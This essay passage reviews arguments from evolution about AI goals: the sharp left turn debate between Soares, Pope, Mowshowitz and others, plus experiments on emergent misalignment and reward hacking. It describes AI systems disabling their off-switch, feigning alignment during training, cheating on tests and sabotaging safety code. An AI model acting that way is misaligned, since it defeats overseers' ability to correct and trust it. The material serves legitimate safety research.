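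Thorstad also argues that distant dangers are less urgent, because later generations will know more and safety methods designed for today's systems may not suit future ones. This is a good reason not to spend everything on AI safety now if the danger is a century away, but it is much weaker if gradual growth is already under way, since companies may come to depend on AI systems long before anyone is sure what those systems will do with the power they have acquired.

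## What evolution suggests about the goals of machines

People have drawn three different conclusions about machines from the fact that natural selection shaped human motives. The first is a warning that a machine, having a different history, will lack the compassion selection gave people unless its makers put it there. The second is a reassurance that a machine will lack the urge to dominate, which people got from selection too. The third treats evolution as a precedent for training. Selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception, so developers who train a system for one purpose may get a system that pursues another. Recent writers rely mostly on the third argument, and critics have attacked it the most.

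### What a machine would not inherit

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, starts from the premise that nearly everyone in a species has the same complex machinery. For example, everyone can get angry, though some people lose their temper more easily than others. This is because complex mechanisms have to build on genes that are already common. If a brain mechanism needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have the whole mechanism, so selection could hardly favour it.

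Our ancestors could therefore predict one another by imagining themselves in the other's place. People still do this with things that aren't human. Yudkowsky describes a study in which psychologists told people stories about an imaginary computer called Uncomp, whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People who answered questions about the stories or retold them tended to describe Uncomp as if it had human limits.

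His argument about motives has four steps:

1. Compassion, loyalty and a sense of fairness depend on complex machinery in the brain.
2. Selection built that machinery because it helped human ancestors to leave descendants.
3. A machine will not share that history.
4. So it will have these motives only if something else supplies them.

This does not imply that machines will be hostile. Yudkowsky calls it a fallacy to go straight from what a superintelligence could do to what it will do. In his example, someone reasons that greater intelligence makes larger cheesecakes possible, and so predicts a future full of cheesecakes the size of cities, without considering whether the superintelligence would want to make any. It is the same mistake to conclude that AI will cure diseases, or that it will wipe out humanity, just because it could.

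The argument works well for a machine that programmers write from scratch. It is weaker for language models, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which could be the "something else" in step 4. A model that predicts how a jealous colleague will finish a sentence must represent jealousy in some way. A model can represent a motive without having it, but developers then train the model to act as a particular character, which they build from what it learned from people. This makes humane motives more likely than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, but it also makes spite and ambition more likely, since people write about those too.

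### The missing drive to dominate

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in the history of primates. They said that intelligence is only a means, like horns or sharp claws, and that natural selection supplied the goals, including survival. They argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They also suggested that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, since male Asian elephants frequently fight for dominance while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

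The psychologist Steven Pinker makes much the same case in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thinks a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old American comic strip, which use their considerable ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. He compares the fear of AI takeover to worrying that jet planes, because they fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and seize our cattle.

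Yudkowsky could accept most of this. In 2001 he had already titled a section of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait". The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine without a survival instinct still has a reason to survive if surviving helps it reach its goal. Omohundro's argument for this did not assume that the machine had evolved.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this reply to Zador and LeCun in an online debate in October 2019. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch it off before it finishes, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee and has a 1% chance of being switched off. It can expect 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses the button. So it presses the button, although it has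 no wish to dominate anyone.

LeCun answered that the robot's interest in preserving itself ends once the coffee arrives, and that designers would have to be extremely foolish to leave safeguards out of its objective. A penalty of 0.05 points for pressing the button would be enough to deter the robot, because it would then expect only 0.95 points from pressing it. But the designers would have to think of the button first, and a penalty on one way of gaining power would not discourage the others. LeCun also expected designers to add new terms to the objective as problems appeared. That is sensible while the machine is weak, but Russell's robot would have a reason to stop them.

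Zador, LeCun and Pinker are right that machines will not inherit a primate's love of status. But a machine might still seek power because power is useful for its task, and how useful depends on the task. Power is of very little use to a system that translates a document and then stops, but of great use to one that has to keep a company profitable for ten years.

Machines might also acquire selfish motives by evolving. Companies keep the AI systems that do well and abandon the rest, and this selection could favour systems that deceive people and gather power. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this process is more like domestication than natural selection, because people do the selecting and can choose docile systems. They agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they began to reproduce and compete without human supervision. A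 paper on "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* disputed their view, and Boudry then defended it in *What Does AI Want?*, where he answers the title question with "nothing much".

The comparison with domestication is reasonable, but breeders can select only for the behaviour they see. This hardly matters with dogs, because they can't work out what the breeder is looking for and act accordingly, whereas a capable AI system might be able to.

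### Contraception as a precedent

The use of evolution as a precedent for training goes back to essays that Yudkowsky wrote in late 2007. Natural selection favours traits that increase inclusive fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its own offspring and its relatives. In "Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers", he stressed that animals have particular drives that used to increase fitness, rather than the goal of increasing it. For example, a taste for sugar and fat helped human ancestors find scarce calories, but it now leads people to eat chocolate bars.

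"Thou Art Godshatter" applied the same idea to sex. Nobody had a clear concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, so selection could not have made people pursue it deliberately. Instead, it gave them many separate desires. Selection favoured the desire for sex because sex led to children, but people enjoy sex whether or not it can lead to a child, so they kept the desire when reliable contraception let them avoid having children. These essays were mainly about why human values are so complicated, but they contained the central idea of the later argument about AI.

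Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues turned the analogy with evolution into a claim about machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training searches for a network that scores well on some objective. The resulting network might itself search for plans that serve an objective, which need not match the one used in training. The paper calls such a network a "mesa-optimiser" and cites humans as an example from nature. It also gives the example of a cleaning robot that has come to value sweeping dusty floors. This robot scores well in training, where sweeping makes floors clean. Once in use, it might scatter the dust so that it can sweep again.

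The paper adds that a system could behave well until its training ended if it understood that it was in training and wanted to keep its own objective. Human evolution has no real parallel to this deception, because our ancestors didn't know about natural selection, which had no plans they could have disrupted.

In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Soares combined this mismatch in goals with a jump in capabilities, and named the combination the "sharp left turn". Apes could not have eaten for the sake of inclusive fitness, since they couldn't reason about it. Their human descendants came to understand that selection had favoured inclusive fitness, but did not adopt it as their goal. They kept eating and having sex for the same reasons as before, and they invented condoms.

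Soares expects something similar in AI because false beliefs cause failures that lead people to correct them, while wrong goals don't get corrected in the same way. An engineer with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, whatever she wants the bridges for. Learning to reason well about steel also helps her reason about other things.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to argue that developers can't predict what goals a trained system will end up with. Someone who knew that selection had rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food might have predicted a liking for sugar. Ice cream would have been much harder to predict, as would sucralose, a sweetener people value because it tastes sweet without providing the energy. They argue that a system could likewise satisfy its developers throughout training and still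 pursue very different goals once it had the power to create new options.

Human evolution does show that strong selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things. It is a single case, though, so it can't show how often this happens or how large the mismatch will usually be. Also, nobody was checking whether people had begun to want the wrong things as they evolved, whereas developers can test a system for this and train it again.

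### Pope's objection

Pope argues that the human jump in capabilities had a specific cause that AI development lacks. His essay won first prize in a contest that Open Philanthropy ran for essays on AI. The argument has five steps:

1. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives, and nearly all of it is lost when they die. Only genes reach the next generation, so the species improves no faster than selection allows.
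2. Learning is much faster than selection. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person makes about 1.2 billion updates for every single step of selection.
3. Culture let people pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.
4. Human capabilities therefore shot up once culture could accumulate, although individual brains had been improving steadily.
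5. Gradient descent, the method that developers use to train networks, works directly on the network, which keeps what it learns. No vast store of discarded learning is waiting for someone to start saving it.

Pope concedes that developers train each new model from scratch. But each model uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the earlier computation would not speed things up much. He thinks a developer could repeat the human jump for the same reasons only by giving an unsupervised inner learner billions of times as much optimisation as the outer training process. He compares this to a carmaker using landmines as hubcaps. Researchers have tried two-level training, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer loop, and later work got about the same results with almost no inner-loop computation.

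This extends the cultural account of human success, and it is a good reason not to expect the same jump in machines from the same cause. Step 4 makes the change seem sharper than it probably was, since many animals have some culture. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to crack nuts by watching their elders. Step 5 has also become less secure. A language model that works on a task for hours can learn a lot about it, but often loses most of this when the task ends. If developers found a reliable way for models to keep and share these lessons, progress could speed up for much the same reason it did in humans, although the gain would probably be much smaller than a billionfold.

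Pope makes a separate objection to the contraception example. People who use contraception did not grow up on the savanna and then move to a city. They grew up in the modern world and learned their values there, so he regards ancient and modern humans as two different training runs. The disagreement comes down to which parts of the human story correspond to which parts of AI development:

| Human case | Counterpart in AI, as Soares uses it | Counterpart in AI, as Pope uses it |
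|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Developers' search for better designs and training methods |
| The genome | The trained network | The design and the training method |
| One person's lifetime of learning | What the system does after training | One training run |
| Modern people using contraception | A trained system that meets new options | A new system trained on different data |

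Pope's version seems closer to how developers work, since a genome is far too small to specify an adult's knowledge, while a trained network contains the model's knowledge. But it isn't entirely comforting, because people don't simply come to want whatever their brains reward. For example, many people who know that heroin would be intensely pleasurable don't want to take it. So even learning within a single lifetime can produce goals that differ from the signals that shaped them, and whether the result is good depends on the details.

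### Mowshowitz's reply and the question of evidence

Mowshowitz replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that evolution must be at least some evidence. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people deliberately tried to maximise their genetic fitness, he argued, anyone who saw this would be less worried about AI. Seeing the opposite should therefore make people somewhat more worried.

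In a comment, Pope put the dispute in terms of probabilities. The question is whether powerful learning processes have some general tendency towards sharp left turns. As Pope describes it, Soares thinks the human jump was nearly certain if there is such a tendency and very unlikely if there isn't. Pope thinks it was nearly certain in both cases, because the loss and sudden preservation of learning would have caused it anyway. Bayes's rule shows how much depends on this. Suppose that someone gives the general tendency a 20% chance before considering human history, and that the jump was certain if the tendency exists:

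| Chance of the human jump without a general tendency | Chance of a general tendency after learning of the jump |
|---|---|
| 5% | 83% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% |

Mowshowitz's reasoning is correct if human history could easily have gone differently. If Pope's mechanism made the jump inevitable, the alternative history was impossible, so the fact that it didn't happen is not evidence. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since nobody understands human evolution well enough to be sure the jump was inevitable. Evolution would then justify some extra worry, but much less than the analogy's defenders claim.

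Mowshowitz also argues that Pope allows for dangers very similar to the one he rejects. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very quickly if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks both resemble people creating material to teach the next generation, which Pope says caused the human jump. Pope expects these processes to be less abrupt and to leave time for experiments. He also lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects none of the advances to seriously disrupt any of the techniques. Mowshowitz calls this weak evidence because it all concerns systems of roughly similar ability, while the worry is about much more capable ones.

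His best point may be about supervision. Reproductive fitness has always restrained culture to some degree. Celibate religious movements, for example, stayed limited in size because they had to recruit other people's children. But this restraint worked better when culture changed slowly, and people in many modern cultures now have very few children. Developers could face a similar problem if a system's behaviour changed faster than they could examine it.

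### Whether evolution succeeded

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues instead that evolution is a precedent for successful alignment. If evolution has a goal, he says, it is something like maximizing the number of copies of a species' genes. There are more than eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so by this measure humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, he would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had done so. He adds that selection kept adjusting human drives as human abilities grew, and that many people do want descendants, including the nobles who cared about their bloodlines.

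Critics in the comments answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. One commenter imagined a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours but reduces everyone's fertility a little with each copy in the population. The gene would spread to the whole species even if this drove the species extinct. By this standard, the question is whether people try to make their own genes more common, and most people with the means to raise ten children choose to have far fewer.

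Cannell replies that the choice of measure makes no difference, because people fear a total failure from AI and humans are plainly not one. He is right that the human case does not show that misaligned goals lead to disaster for the process that produced them. But this success may not last. Human numbers more than doubled after the contraceptive pill arrived in 1960, but the United Nations reported in 2022 that about two-thirds of people lived in countries where women had too few children to keep the population stable in the long run. Groups that want more children may eventually reverse this, as other commenters noted, because natural selection has unlimited time to act. Developers, by contrast, might not get a second chance with a system that had become powerful enough to resist them.

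### Byrnes's version

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had pointed out in a comment on Pope's essay that language models did not learn autonomously as people do. He rebuilt the argument on this difference in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse: An Opinionated Review* (2025). In his account, autonomous learning requires generating new ideas, selecting the ones that work, and keeping them so that later ideas can build on them. Humanity developed science this way without a teacher. DeepMind's AlphaZero did something similar for board games by playing against itself.

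A system that learns like this can keep improving long after it has learned what people know. It will then have options that nobody considered during its training, and its developers won't know how its goals apply to them. This version of the argument uses evolution only as an illustration, so Pope's objection to the analogy weakens it much less. The argument would also explain why models that learn mainly by imitating human text have shown no sharp left turn so far.

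AlphaZero shows that autonomous learning does not by itself change a system's goals. It became far better than human players but kept trying to win, because after every game it received a result determined by the rules. Pope thinks that autonomous learning mostly depends on judging a result being easier than producing it. Automatic tests make this true for much of mathematics and programming. They can't determine whether a new plan for running a hospital is what people would want, so a system could keep getting better at planning while nothing kept its goals consistent with what people want. This version of the argument therefore applies best to systems that developers train heavily on automatically checked work and then trust with work that can't be checked that way.

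### Experiments on trained models

Researchers can now look directly for unintended goals in networks. In an early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles. It kept its abilities in the new setting but had learned the wrong goal, as people did with sugar. Unlike evolution, the researchers could find the cause and correct it. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common.

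In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the grader records a pass. They then rewarded the model for passing tests on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, which they had chosen because they allowed cheating.

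The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be aligned in half of its responses. When they gave it work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved on some longer tasks it carried out by itself.

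They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other bad behaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The effect of the training apparently depended on what the cheating implied about the kind of system the model was, as well as on which actions earned a reward.

Betley, Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which appeared in *Nature* in revised form in 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including suggestions that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. In another version of the training data, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class.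 The code was just as flawed, but the model trained on it did not become broadly misaligned.

These results bear on the goals premise more directly than evolution does because they concern the process that developers use. Researchers can also train the same network twice with one instruction changed and compare the outcomes, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution. Here the instruction mattered a great deal, which neither side of the argument about evolution would have predicted, because natural selection involves no instructions.

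The experiments partly support Soares, because rewarding one behaviour also produced others that nobody wanted. They also support Pope's view that people should study AI training itself, and his expectation that they could do so while systems were still manageable. But both research teams chose training material that made unwanted behaviour likely. A model that sabotages code in 12% of cases may be acting like the sort of assistant that cheats, without having any lasting goal of its own. Neither experiment tested what happens when a well-behaved system becomes much more capable. A developer could test this by improving such a system only on tasks that a computer can check, and measuring at each stage whether it still behaves well on tasks that a computer can't check.
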